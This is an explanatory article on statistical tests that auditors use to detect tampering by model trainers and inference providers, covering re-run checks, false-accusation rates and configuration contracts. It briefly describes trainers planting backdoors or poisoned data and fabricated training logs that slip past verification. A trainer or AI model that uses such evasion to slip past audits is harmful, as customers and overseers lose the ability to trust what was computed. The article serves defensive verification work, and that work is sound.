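# Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Accusing a Model Trainer or Provider of Tampering

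## What is being tested when a trainer or provider is checked

Statistical hypothesis testing is a method for deciding whether data are surprising enough to reject a stated assumption. Auditors of artificial intelligence use it to check whether a company that trained or ran a model for someone else did the computation it agreed to do. Training means adjusting a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps on batches of data. Inference means running the finished model to get answers. Both need expensive hardware, so customers often pay others to do them and see only the result.

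A trainer or provider does the work, and a verifier, who may be a customer, a marketplace, an auditor or a regulator, checks it. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a start-up that pays a trainer to adapt a large model to its teaching material. The trainer could add data that spreads misinformation, plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that certain prompts set off), or stop early and keep the savings. The paper also includes a judge, who can recompute only a small part of the training and may penalise the trainer for bad work or the auditor for a false alarm. Inference providers can cheat more simply, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out. They can advertise a model with 405 billion parameters and serve one with 70 billion, or serve a quantised copy, with weights rounded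 to fewer bits to save memory.

A verifier can repeat the computation and compare the numbers, but they usually differ even when everybody is honest. Computers hold most of a model's numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every addition, so the total of a long sum depends on the order of adding. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Different types of GPU, the chips that do most AI computation, split long sums in different ways. On a single server the split can change with the number of requests in progress, which Thinking Machines identifies as the main reason that a service's answers vary. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a trial in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through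 one model, with random sampling switched off, gave 80 different outputs. The verifier has to distinguish tampering from honest noise, which is the differences that hardware, software or scheduling cause when nobody has deviated from what was agreed.

### Three kinds of check

A verifier with access to the training records can re-run parts of the training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) sets out the procedure that later schemes adapt. The trainer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every *k* steps, and records the data used in each step, a cryptographic signature of those data, and settings such as the learning rate. The verifier first checks the starting weights, which must either look like draws from the random distribution that the trainer named or come with a proof of their own. For each pass through the data, the verifier then picks the intervals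 between checkpoints where the weights moved furthest, since shortcuts tend to leave large jumps. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen interval, repeats the *k* steps on the recorded data, and measures the distance between the result and the trainer's next checkpoint. If the distance exceeds a tolerance, δ, the proof fails.

The intervals have to be short because the error of a re-run grows with the number of steps. Jia and colleagues measured this on a small image classifier, expressing the error as a fraction of the distance between two models trained separately from scratch. Repeating one step gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the whole run of 78,000 steps, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, gave 0.955, so the re-run ended almost as far from the original as a separately trained model would. Software settings meant to force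 determinism only reduced this to 0.569, and they lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. The tolerance must be above the largest error from an honest re-run and below the distance between unrelated models, which leaves a wide range for short intervals but hardly any for long ones.

A wide gap also leaves room for cheating. Other researchers have since forged logs that pass the check, which Srivastava and colleagues attribute to the tolerance verifiers must allow for hardware differences. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a recent descendant of the method, still re-runs intervals but picks them at random after the trainer has committed to the checkpoints. The verifier sets the tolerance by re-running intervals of their own training run and allowing ten times the largest error.

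A verifier who holds a trusted copy of the model can check inference in a similar way. The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's reported output through the copy in a single pass, which is several times faster than generating the text again. For each token (the word fragment that a model emits at each step), the verifier measures how far the provider's choice is from the copy's own. DiFR, the method of Karvonen and colleagues, calculates its score from these gaps. In other schemes, the provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal activations along with the text. Karvonen and colleagues note that a provider could defeat these schemes by writing any text it liked, running the right model over it afterwards, and sending a perfect record.

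Many customers have no logs and no record of the random numbers used to generate an answer. They can only send prompts and read the answers, so they have to check a service by comparing its answers with those from a reference copy of the advertised model. Cai and colleagues tested a version that reduces this comparison to one number, based on how often two answers have the same token in the same position. To judge whether the number is large, the verifier shuffles the answers between the two collections, recomputes the number, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the provider is honest, the labels "service" and "reference" carry no information, so the original number should look like the numbers from the shuffled collections.

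This test caught the substitution of quantised copies for three smaller models in fewer than one trial in five, and usually in about one in twenty. At the setting Cai and colleagues used, it also flags an honest provider one time in twenty, so it did hardly better than chance.

### Hypotheses, scores and errors

The verifier makes the same kind of decision however it gathers the evidence. The null hypothesis, H₀, is that the party did what was agreed, so any discrepancy comes only from honest noise. The alternative hypothesis, H₁, is that the party deviated. A discrepancy score, *S*, measures how far the reported result lies from the verifier's own re-run or reference. *S* is a distance between weights in proof-of-learning and a difference between collections of text in the outside test. The verifier chooses a threshold, τ, and the test flags the party when *S* is greater than τ.

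This rule can go wrong in two ways. It can flag an honest party, and the probability of that is the false-accusation rate, which statisticians call the type I error rate and write α. It can also pass a party who did tamper, a type II error. Power is the probability that the test flags a tamperer, or one minus the rate of missed tampering. In symbols:

- α = P(*S* > τ, given H₀)
- power = P(*S* > τ, given H₁)

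The two hypotheses are not symmetric. A score below the threshold could come from honest noise, but it could also come from a good deal of tampering, so it does not establish honesty.

Verifiers often report a p-value instead of a verdict, which is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a score at least as high as the one they observed. In the shuffling test, the p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that produce a score at least as high as the real one. Flagging every party whose p-value falls below 1% is equivalent to setting the threshold at the score that honest parties exceed 1% of the time. A p-value describes how honest parties score, so it does not give the probability that this particular party is honest.

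The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed score is under tampering than under honesty. A ratio of 1 means the score favours neither hypothesis.

### A running example

The following example is invented, and its numbers stay the same throughout. A trainer logs a 96-layer model's training run as 1,000 intervals between checkpoints. The verifier re-runs an interval and computes a discrepancy score, scaled so that untampered intervals have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the scores of untampered intervals are normally distributed, and tampering with an interval adds 2 to its score without changing the spread.

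With the threshold at 2.33, the test flags an honest interval only if it lands at least 2.33 standard deviations above its average, and 1% do. A tampered interval already has an average of 2, so it has to land only 0.33 above that, and 37% do. If 1% seems too many false flags, the verifier can raise the threshold to 3.09. The test then flags only 0.1% of honest intervals, but it also flags only 14% of tampered ones, because they now have to land 1.09 above their average.

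| Threshold | Honest intervals flagged (α) | Tampered intervals flagged (power) | Tampered intervals missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 16% | 84% | 16% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 64% | 36% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 63% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 14% | 86% |
| 4.00 | 0.003% | 2% | 98% |

No threshold, whether or not it is in this table, brings both error rates to zero, because the two bell curves overlap and an honest interval can produce any score that a tampered one can. Raising the threshold flags fewer honest intervals but also fewer tampered ones. The sum of the two error rates is smallest at a threshold of 1, where the curves cross, and even there each error happens 16% of the time. Honest scores have no upper limit, so the only way to guarantee that no honest interval is ever flagged is to flag nothing.

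Nguyen and colleagues observed both errors with one small image model. Their score runs from about 0, for an interval that the re-run reproduces, to 1, for an interval that nobody computed. One partly fabricated run passed because the only suspect interval in the sample contained 35 genuine steps out of 50 and so scored 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65. The same check rejected about 3% of honest runs of that architecture. A tighter tolerance would have caught the fabricated run but rejected more honest ones.

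The ROC curve plots power against the false-accusation rate as the threshold moves, from the corner where the test flags nobody to the corner where it flags everybody. A useless score gives a diagonal, with power equal to α throughout, which is close to what Cai and colleagues found for the smaller quantised models. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen tampered case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. It is 0.92 in the running example and 0.5 for a useless score.

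### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

A rule other than "flag high scores" might catch more tampering for the same number of false accusations. *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) identifies the best rule when both hypotheses are "simple", meaning that each one fixes the probability of every possible result. By their lemma, the likelihood-ratio test has the greatest power of all tests with the same false-accusation rate (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Neyman-Pearson lemma*). This test flags a result when its likelihood ratio exceeds a cut-off, *c*, which the verifier chooses to give the α they want.

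α limits the total probability of flagging an honest party. Adding a possible score to the list of scores to flag raises that total by the probability that an honest party produces the score, and raises the chance of catching a tamperer by the probability that a tamperer produces it. The likelihood ratio is the second probability divided by the first, so the best way to catch tamperers within a fixed α is to add the scores with the highest likelihood ratios first.

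The proof compares the likelihood-ratio rule with any other rule that has the same α. Scores that both rules flag add the same amount to the power of each, so only the scores that one rule flags and the other doesn't matter. Scores flagged only by the likelihood-ratio rule have a ratio above *c*, and scores flagged only by the other rule have a ratio of *c* or less. Since the two rules have the same α, an honest party's score falls in either group with the same probability *q*. A tamperer's score then falls in the first group with probability at least *c* × *q* and in the second with probability at most *c* × *q*, so the other rule cannot have higher power.

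In the running example, the likelihood ratio of a score *s* is exp(2*s* − 2). It equals 1 at a score of 1, about 14 at 2.33 and about 65 at 3.09. Because the ratio always rises with the score, flagging high ratios is the same as flagging high scores, so a simple threshold on the score is the best test available. A verifier could instead flag scores above 2.58 or below −2.58. That rule also flags 1% of honest intervals, but it catches only 28% of tampered ones, compared with 37% for the single threshold, because half of its false alarms come from very low scores, which tampering almost never produces.

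A p-value can make the evidence against a trainer look stronger than it is. By the formula, a score of 2.5 has a likelihood ratio of only 20, but its p-value of 0.6% could be misread as odds of 160 to 1 against the trainer.

The lemma requires a full description of how tampered scores are distributed, which a verifier usually doesn't have. The verifier can do without it in the running example, because the same threshold rule is best whether tampering adds 1 or 3 to the score. In other cases, the best test depends on the kind of tampering. One statistic that Nguyen and colleagues compute from a training record detected every run in which the trainer had reversed the sign of 30% or more of the gradients, the quantities that determine which way each training step moves the weights. But the same statistic can't detect a trainer who skips the end of the run and fills the record with slightly altered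 copies of earlier, genuine entries.

For those fabricated records, none of the general anomaly detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tried scored above 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and no choice of threshold could make them useful. The lemma gives the best rule for the available evidence, but here that evidence barely distinguished fabricated records from genuine ones. Re-running ten random intervals provided different evidence and caught every run in which half the record was fabricated.

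### When an equality check is enough

These difficulties all come from noise in honest runs. If the verifier and the party being checked can produce identical bits, every honest score is exactly 0 and the verifier can flag any difference. The false-accusation rate is then zero, and the verifier detects any tampering that changes the result in an interval it re-runs.

Equality can also be the only workable standard. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, planted faults in the final rounding stage of a quantised model's calculations and ran a set of conformance checks on the results. Four of the five kinds of fault passed every check. Such a fault moves an output by at most one step, to the next number the format can represent, and a check must tolerate at least one step to allow for legitimate rounding differences. Chen therefore restricts the model's scaling factors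 to powers of two. Two standard pieces of GPU software then agree exactly at all 196 layers of a small language model, up from 8, so the verifier can demand equality.

Repeating a result on the same machine is much easier than repeating it on a different one. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, call the first property determinism and the second reproducibility. An audit on the verifier's own hardware needs reproducibility. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a library of operations that return the same bits on different hardware. Donaghy and colleagues used RepOps to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, fixing the order of every sum and of the training data, so that anyone can replay a single step on an ordinary computer and compare it with the published run. Training was about five times slower than with standard optimised software. Srivastava and colleagues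 got exact agreement between three types of GPU by having the trainer compute at higher precision than the model needs, round the results, and log the close rounding decisions for the auditor to copy.

Inference can be made reproducible with much less overhead. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that unmodified software repeats its results bit for bit once the verifier knows the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided between chips, and how many requests the server processed together. The exceptions were a few routines in which the order of addition depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Cankaya did not test training, where such routines are more common. Changing the arithmetic can also make results reproducible. In *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*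 (2026), a small language model gives identical output on an Apple laptop chip and an AMD server processor. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results across three generations of NVIDIA GPU, though only for the model's linear layers.

Exact comparison cannot detect fabrication in intervals that nobody re-runs. If a trainer fabricates one interval in ten and the verifier checks ten at random, the verifier misses the fabrication about 35% of the time, however precise the comparison. Exact comparison also requires the provider to either adopt the agreed arithmetic or keep the records that a re-run needs, and a customer who can only send prompts gets neither. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary for similar reasons, since real services run on several types of GPU with custom software,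 and customers want to compare providers that have no common set-up.

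## Stating the charge: what counts as honest and what counts as tampering

The null hypothesis is that the party kept to the agreement, so the verifier has to know what the agreement permits before testing. Most agreements permit several ways of doing the work. For example, a training contract may leave the choice of GPU to the trainer, and a provider can often add a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) without changing the model. Each permitted way of running the model is an authorised configuration, and each can shift the verifier's scores.

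The running example has a simple null hypothesis, because every untampered interval's score comes from the same bell curve. A composite null allows more than one distribution. If the agreement permits two types of GPU and scores differ between them, the null becomes composite, because an honest trainer's scores could come from either type's curve, and the verifier may not know which.

A test of a composite null has a separate false-accusation rate in each authorised configuration. Its overall rate is the highest of these:

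α = max over authorised configurations *g* of P(flag, given an honest party using *g*)

Averaging the false accusation rate across configurations would hide the worst case. Suppose a contract permits nine equally common configurations, and a test flags every honest party using one of them and none using the other eight. The false accusation rate is then 11% on average but 100% for honest parties using that configuration.

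The null hypothesis has to cover every authorised configuration. Rejecting it establishes only that the party wasn't using a configuration on the verifier's list, and if the list leaves out an authorised one, that can be true of an honest party.

Many published tests nevertheless compare a service with one reference. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), the alternative hypothesis includes any observable deviation from the reference model, even one caused by text that the provider inserts into the prompt. *AgentProv* (2026) also tests for equality with one trusted copy, but it looks at which of several equivalent tools the model picks, on the reasoning that a provider's system prompt changes the model's wording but need not change its choice of tool. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) re-implemented both methods and ran them on honest services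 in nine permitted configurations of one model. The tool-choice test flagged 51% of the honest audits and the rank test 70%, although both should flag about 5%.

### A contract that lists the permitted configurations

Lu and colleagues study coding agents, programs that use a language model to read, edit and run code. The provider controls the model's weights, number format, sampling settings and reasoning mode, and any text added to the prompt. The verifier controls the tasks and the program that passes them to the model, but sees only what any customer would see.

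Lu and colleagues begin with a "deployment contract", made up of the claimed model and a finite list of configurations. For Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, the list has nine entries: the default settings, a preset for step-by-step reasoning, two presets with reasoning switched off, two kinds of system prompt, a set of project notes added to the context, and two versions with weights in an 8-bit format. They took these from public sources such as the model's documentation and common practice among providers. A service is honest if it runs the claimed model in one of these configurations throughout the audit, and the verifier doesn't need to know which one.

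The verifier builds a calibration set for each configuration by running the genuine model on coding tasks, then gives the same kind of coding tasks to the service. Each task runs twice, with one difference between the runs, such as whether the agent is told to check its work. The verifier scores the sessions in several ways, for example by the number of model calls or by how the agent moves between inspecting, editing and testing.

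For each configuration and each score, the verifier runs a permutation test (the shuffling test from the previous section) on the difference between the service's average score and the calibration average. The verifier makes 1,999 shuffles and swaps labels only among tasks of the same type, so that differences between types don't affect the result. The test keeps to its stated false-accusation rate even if the scores don't follow a bell curve, and no matter how far apart the configurations are.

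A further permutation step merges the scores from the coding sessions into one p-value per configuration. The verifier also sends separate probes, short prompts outside the coding sessions, and each probe gives its own p-value. With *E* probes there are 1 + *E* p-values for each configuration. The verifier takes the smallest and multiplies it by 1 + *E*, because the smallest of several p-values is often low by luck. In symbols, for configuration *g*:

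p(*g*) = (1 + *E*) × the smallest p-value for *g*, capped at 1

The verifier rejects the claim only if p(*g*) is at most α for every configuration in the contract. The models with public weights have two probes, so at an α of 5%, each configuration must have at least one piece of evidence against it with a p-value of 1.7% or less.

The order of these steps matters. In the following invented case, a provider serves a substitute under a contract with two configurations, A and B:

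| Evidence | p-value against A | p-value against B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding sessions | 0.001 | 0.60 |
| Probe | 0.70 | 0.001 |

An honest service has to be in one configuration at a time, so a single configuration must fit both kinds of evidence. Neither does here, because the coding sessions fit only B and the probe fits only A. After doubling, p(A) and p(B) are both 0.002, so the verifier rejects the claim. A verifier who took each kind of evidence separately would let the service pass. Lu and colleagues saw this effect when they served substitutes in permitted configurations. Their rule caught a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B in every audit, compared with 67% of audits when each kind of evidence could match a different configuration. For a 6-bit copy of Devstral, the figures were 100% and 33%.

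### Why the rule protects every honest provider

Suppose an honest provider is using configuration *h*. The permutation test and the multiplication by 1 + *E* ensure that p(*h*) ≤ α with probability at most α. The verifier can reject the claim only if every configuration's value, including p(*h*), is at most α. The probability of a false accusation is therefore at most α, whichever configuration *h* is and however large the audit is.

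The verifier doesn't have to correct for running nine tests, one for each configuration. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains a similar case, in which a researcher tests two null hypotheses, at most one of which can be true, and draws a conclusion only after rejecting both. The conclusion can be wrong only if the researcher rejects the true hypothesis, which happens with probability at most α.

The guarantee holds only if the calibration runs match what an honest service does in each configuration, the verifier fixes the scores before calibrating, and the provider stays in one configuration during the audit. An honest provider that moves requests between 16-bit and 8-bit servers as demand changes would match neither calibration set, so the contract would have to list that mixture as a separate configuration. Continuous settings, such as the sampling temperature, which controls how random the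 output is, need a grid of entries. Between grid points, the limit on false accusations loosens as the grid gets coarser and the audit gets larger.

### Results for eight models

Lu and colleagues tested claims about eight models, three with public weights and five commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The tests used two agent programs and three collections of coding tasks, and covered 18 settings and about 37,000 agent sessions. They involved 44 models in total, most of them possible substitutes.

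For Qwen3.5-27B, testing honest services against only the default configuration flagged 68.6% of audits. With all nine configurations in the contract included in the null hypothesis, the test flagged 1.4%. For the other seven models, the one-configuration test flagged between 5.6% and 86.8% of honest audits, and the full-contract test flagged between 0% and 7.1%. Both tests used the same kinds of score and probe, so the improvement came from the broader null hypothesis.

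The full test also detected nearly all the substitutes. Its area under the ROC curve averaged 0.992 over the 18 settings, and none of the six earlier methods averaged above 0.77. It did worst on blends of Devstral's weights with those of its predecessor. When the predecessor contributed a quarter or less, the blend changed the agent's behaviour less than the permitted changes did.

The measured false-accusation rates are less conclusive than the theorem. Lu and colleagues call a method valid in a setting if the 95% confidence interval for its false-accusation rate starts at or below 5%. A method that flags 7.1% of 84 honest audits therefore passes, because the interval runs from 2.7% to 14.9%. They also reused the same honest sessions in ten random splits, so the audits were not independent and the intervals are probably too narrow. They settled the rule for admitting probes only after an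 earlier version of the test had rejected honest services. These problems are far too small to explain the gap between 68.6% and 1.4%, but the results don't establish that the rate is below 5% in every setting.

### Why more data makes a wrong null worse

A larger audit usually makes a test more reliable. If the null leaves out an authorised configuration, a larger audit makes false accusations more likely. The proof takes three steps:

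1. A test is consistent if, whenever the true distribution differs from the null, the probability of a flag approaches 1 as the data grow. Verifiers want this property, because it means that enough data will expose any tampering that affects the score.
2. An honest party in the omitted configuration produces scores from a distribution that differs from the null.
3. The probability of flagging this honest party therefore approaches 1 as well.

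The test can flag a trainer for a difference that the agreement permits. In the running example, suppose the verifier scaled the scores using one type of GPU, and the agreement also permits another type on which untampered intervals score 0.2 higher on average, a tenth of what tampering adds. The verifier averages the scores of several intervals and sets the threshold to flag 1% of honest trainers on the first type of GPU. If the scores are independent, the average of *n* scores has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, so the threshold is 2.33/√*n*. The threshold falls towards 0 as *n* grows, while the average on the other type of GPU stays around 0.2.

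| Intervals averaged | Threshold | Honest trainers flagged, GPU in the null | Honest trainers flagged, GPU left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 1% | 1.7% |
| 25 | 0.47 | 1% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 1% | 37% |
| 400 | 0.12 | 1% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 1% | over 99.9% |

A stricter α only delays the problem. Even with α at 0.1%, a verifier who re-ran all 1,000 intervals would flag 99.9% of honest trainers who use the omitted GPU.

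Lu and colleagues measured the same effect in the three models with public weights, using only evidence from coding sessions. As the audit grew from one batch of tasks to four, the share of honest audits that the one-configuration test flagged rose from 23.7% to 37.0%. When the null included every configuration, that share never exceeded 3.9%.

### Why a wider tolerance fails

The obvious fix is to keep one reference and ignore small differences. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) points out that regulators have a similar problem, because a standard test on a large dataset will detect any gap between groups of customers, even one within the legal tolerance. The paper recommends equivalence testing, in which the null hypothesis is that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and a pricing model passes only if the test rejects that hypothesis. This puts the burden of proof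 on the party being checked, which may suit a licensing decision but not an accusation. A verifier can instead keep honesty as the null hypothesis and define it as any average score within a tolerance of the reference.

This works if every permitted change moves the score less than every kind of tampering. For Qwen3.5-27B, permitted changes often moved it more. Lu and colleagues measured the distance of each honest service and each substitute from the default configuration, in standardised units. Three of the permitted configurations had median distances between 4.6 and 13.5. Three altered versions of the model, including the 4-bit copy and one with its tendency to refuse requests removed, had medians between 1.7 and 3.1. Permitted changes affect the sampling or the prompt and so shape the whole session, while these alterations only slightly change the weights.

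Any tolerance wide enough to pass the honest services therefore also passes these altered versions. To give the approach its best chance, Lu and colleagues used the honest audits themselves to choose the smallest tolerance that would pass every permitted configuration. It caught none of the three altered versions and only 26.3% of all audits of substitutes.

The running example shows why separate tests do better. Suppose the agreement permits a number format that raises honest scores by 3, while tampering while using the standard format still adds 2. A tolerance that passes honest trainers in the new format must extend to at least 3, so it also passes a tamperer whose average is 2, however many intervals the verifier re-runs. Now suppose the verifier tests each format separately on 25 intervals, all tampered with. The average score has a standard deviation of 0.2. The tamperer's average of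 2 is ten standard deviations above the honest average for the standard format and five below the honest average for the new one, so the verifier can reject both as explanations.

If the agreement also permitted a configuration that raised honest scores by exactly 2, this score could never expose the tampering. Lu and colleagues prove more generally that adding configurations to a contract can only lower the highest power that any valid test can reach. A provider who wants to cheat therefore has a reason to ask for a long list, and a verifier should permit only the configurations that honest providers need. During an audit, the verifier can ignore configurations that contradict visible facts, such as whether the bill shows hidden reasoning, without weakening the guarantee.

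### Where verifiers have to make a judgement

Even when two runs use the same weights and settings, someone has to decide whether the difference between them counts as honest noise. Karvonen and colleagues faced this decision when they calibrated DiFR, their method of comparing a provider's tokens with those a trusted copy would have chosen. They ran three models honestly on two types of GPU and with two software packages, vLLM and HuggingFace. For two of the models, the choice of package made no visible difference. For the third, Qwen3-30B-A3B, some honest runs were further from the reference than runs with a degraded model:

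| Run of Qwen3-30B-A3B | Average score | Score that 1% of tokens exceed | Tokens outside the verifier's sampling limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, HuggingFace | 0.06 | 2.26 | 0.24% |
| Honest, vLLM on one A100 GPU | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.11% |
| Weights cut to 4 bits | 0.05 | 1.35 | 1.14% |
| Cache cut to 8 bits | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.40% |

The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens, and storing it in 8 bits saves memory. Karvonen and colleagues decided that differences as large as those from an 8-bit cache should not count as noise. They therefore left the HuggingFace runs out of the main honest pool and reported them separately. They also write that the user must decide which differences are acceptable.

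Excluding these runs makes the test more sensitive, but it also risks flagging an honest provider who uses HuggingFace with this model. The reason for the exclusion is not enough to justify it, because the honest A100 runs stayed in the pool even though they were also about as far from the reference as the 8-bit cache runs by the first two measures in the table. The measure in the last column may separate honest runs from degraded ones better, since both degraded models chose tokens outside the verifier's limits more often than either honest run did.

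Karvonen and colleagues count an 8-bit cache as a misconfiguration in their experiments, but they also suggest using one to estimate how much variation a verifier is willing to accept. They treat a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 the same two ways. Each choice is reasonable for some customers, but a provider with an 8-bit cache would fail under the first and could pass under the second.

Karvonen and colleagues were more cautious with public services. When they checked five providers of Llama 3.1 8B, two of those with high scores used an older template for formatting conversations, with an older system prompt. They read high scores as evidence of "a different effective specification" and made no direct claim about the quality of the services.

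Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared providers with each other instead of with a trusted copy. They used OpenRouter, a marketplace where several companies serve the same named model. They asked each company's service for short random strings, which different models generate with different biases, and trained a classifier to tell two companies' strings apart. Across three models and 1,906 answers, the classifier succeeded for 14 of 15 pairs.

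The companies in these 14 pairs could produce different strings without cheating. One company openly advertised a 4-bit version of a DeepSeek model, and its strings differed from those of a competitor advertising an 8-bit version. In another pair, both companies advertised 8-bit versions of Mistral Nemo, yet the classifier separated them perfectly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to differences in low-level GPU software, although the strings alone can't confirm the cause. The classifier failed to separate only one pair, which served Llama 3.3 70B in two different 16-bit formats.

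The null hypothesis in this experiment is that two providers produce the same distribution of strings. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that testing this is different from testing whether a provider's claim is true. Rejecting the null hypothesis doesn't identify which provider differs from the advertised model, and both may be complying with their terms. A verifier who used one company as the reference and treated every detectable difference as tampering would have accused nearly all of that company's competitors.

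Researchers also disagree about which changes count as tampering. *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditing method for inference services, considers it cheating to advertise a 16-bit format and serve an 8-bit one, while some of Lu and colleagues' contracts permit the model developer's own 8-bit release. Zhang and colleagues exclude temperature changes because these changes earn a provider nothing extra when customers pay by the token.

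| Change by the provider | Counts as a deviation in | Permitted or left out in |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights in place of 16-bit | *IMMACULATE* | Lu and colleagues, if the contract lists it |
| Different temperature | Karvonen and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues; Lu and colleagues, if the contract lists it |
| Text added to the prompt | *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* | Lu and colleagues, if the contract lists it |

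### What a written specification must fix before testing

Statistics can't settle these disagreements, because they concern what the customer paid for. The parties have to settle them in writing before the verifier collects any evidence. A usable specification needs to cover at least the following:

- The exact model. A name is not enough, because providers can reuse it. Lu and colleagues cite a DeepSeek notice saying that requests for V4-Flash would temporarily go to V4.1-Flash. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the weights, identifies one version when the weights are available.
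- The authorised configurations. For inference, these include the number formats of the weights and the cache, the sampling settings, the reasoning modes, the conversation template, any added text, and the permitted hardware and software. For training, they include the starting weights, the data and their order, the learning rate, the arithmetic precision and the permitted types of GPU.
- Changes between configurations. The specification should state whether the party may switch during an audit or mix configurations, and how to add a new one. Otherwise a routine software update could look like tampering.
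- Harmless changes that are not on the list. Lu and colleagues give the example of a temperature of 1.3 where the contract doesn't permit it, and they left such cases out of their results. A real verifier will meet them, and the parties should agree whether they count as tampering or as a lesser breach.
- The honest runs that will form the calibration set. The verifier should name the hardware and software before seeing any scores. Dropping honest runs because they score high lowers the threshold, and honest parties with similar set-ups then face more false accusations.
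- The test itself, meaning the score, the amount of data, α and any tolerance. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) requires researchers to fix the tolerance before the experiment. The same applies here, because a verifier who can adjust the test after seeing the scores can usually find a version that flags the party, and the stated α no longer limits the risk to an honest one.

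## Measuring how often the test would accuse an honest party

An α of 1% in a specification is correct only if honest parties score above the threshold 1% of the time. In the running example, the rate comes from assuming that the scores of untampered intervals form a bell curve. A real verifier doesn't know the curve and has to estimate the rate from a calibration set of honest runs.

### Setting the threshold from honest runs

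The simplest method is to sort the honest scores and set the threshold near the top. With 999 honest scores, a verifier willing to flag 1% of honest parties can flag any score above the tenth highest. This threshold is an empirical quantile, and it requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution of honest scores.

The conformal p-value turns the same rule into a p-value. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study its use for deciding whether a new observation comes from the same source as a reference set. With *n* calibration scores, and high scores counting as suspicious, it is:

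p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the party's) / (*n* + 1)

The 1 in the numerator counts the party's own score. Without it, a party who scored above every honest run would get a p-value of 0, which would wrongly imply that an honest party could never score that high.

The p-value is valid if the calibration scores and an honest party's score are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent scores from the same distribution meet this condition. Under exchangeability, an honest party's score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 ranks. Its p-value is 1% or less only if it ranks in the top 1%, which happens at most 1% of the time. Ties only raise the p-value, so they don't make a false accusation more likely.

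With *n* honest runs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1). A verifier with 99 honest runs therefore can't get a p-value below 1%, and a test at the 0.1% level needs at least 999 runs.

*Beyond Validity* (2026) points out that the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the verifier might have collected, not just the one in use. Bates and colleagues show that the true false-accusation rate for a fixed calibration set follows a Beta(ℓ, *n* + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is α(*n* + 1) rounded down. With 999 scores and an α of 1%, nine calibration sets in ten give a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.6%. In the running example, the verifier's threshold would then fall between 2.15 and 2.55 instead of exactly at 2.33. With only 99 scores, one verifier in twenty would have a true rate above 3%.

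Bates and colleagues also show how to raise the p-values so that they are valid, with a chosen level of confidence, for the verifier's particular calibration set. With 1,000 scores and 90% confidence, the lowest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to about 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. An accused party can reasonably ask for the higher p-values, since a single calibration set decides the case.

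### How many honest runs a stated rate needs

Suppose a test flags none of *n* independent honest runs. If its true false-accusation rate is *q*, the probability of this result is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The verifier can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that makes this probability less than 5%. Solving (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The verifier therefore needs about 300 honest runs with no flags to conclude that the rate is below about 1%, and about 3,000 to conclude that it is below about 0.1%.

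If the test flags some honest runs, the verifier can use an exact binomial interval. Its upper limit is the false-accusation rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing that many flags or fewer. The usual approximation, the observed rate plus or minus two standard errors, is unreliable for rare events because after no flags in 50 runs it gives an upper limit of zero.

| False flags among the honest runs | Runs needed to claim a rate below 1% | Runs needed to claim a rate below 0.1% |
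|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |
| 5 | 1,049 | about 10,510 |

In the running example, re-running 3,000 intervals takes as much computing as training the whole model three times. If the contract authorises nine configurations and the noise in honest runs differs between them, the verifier needs 3,000 re-runs for each, or 27,000 in total.

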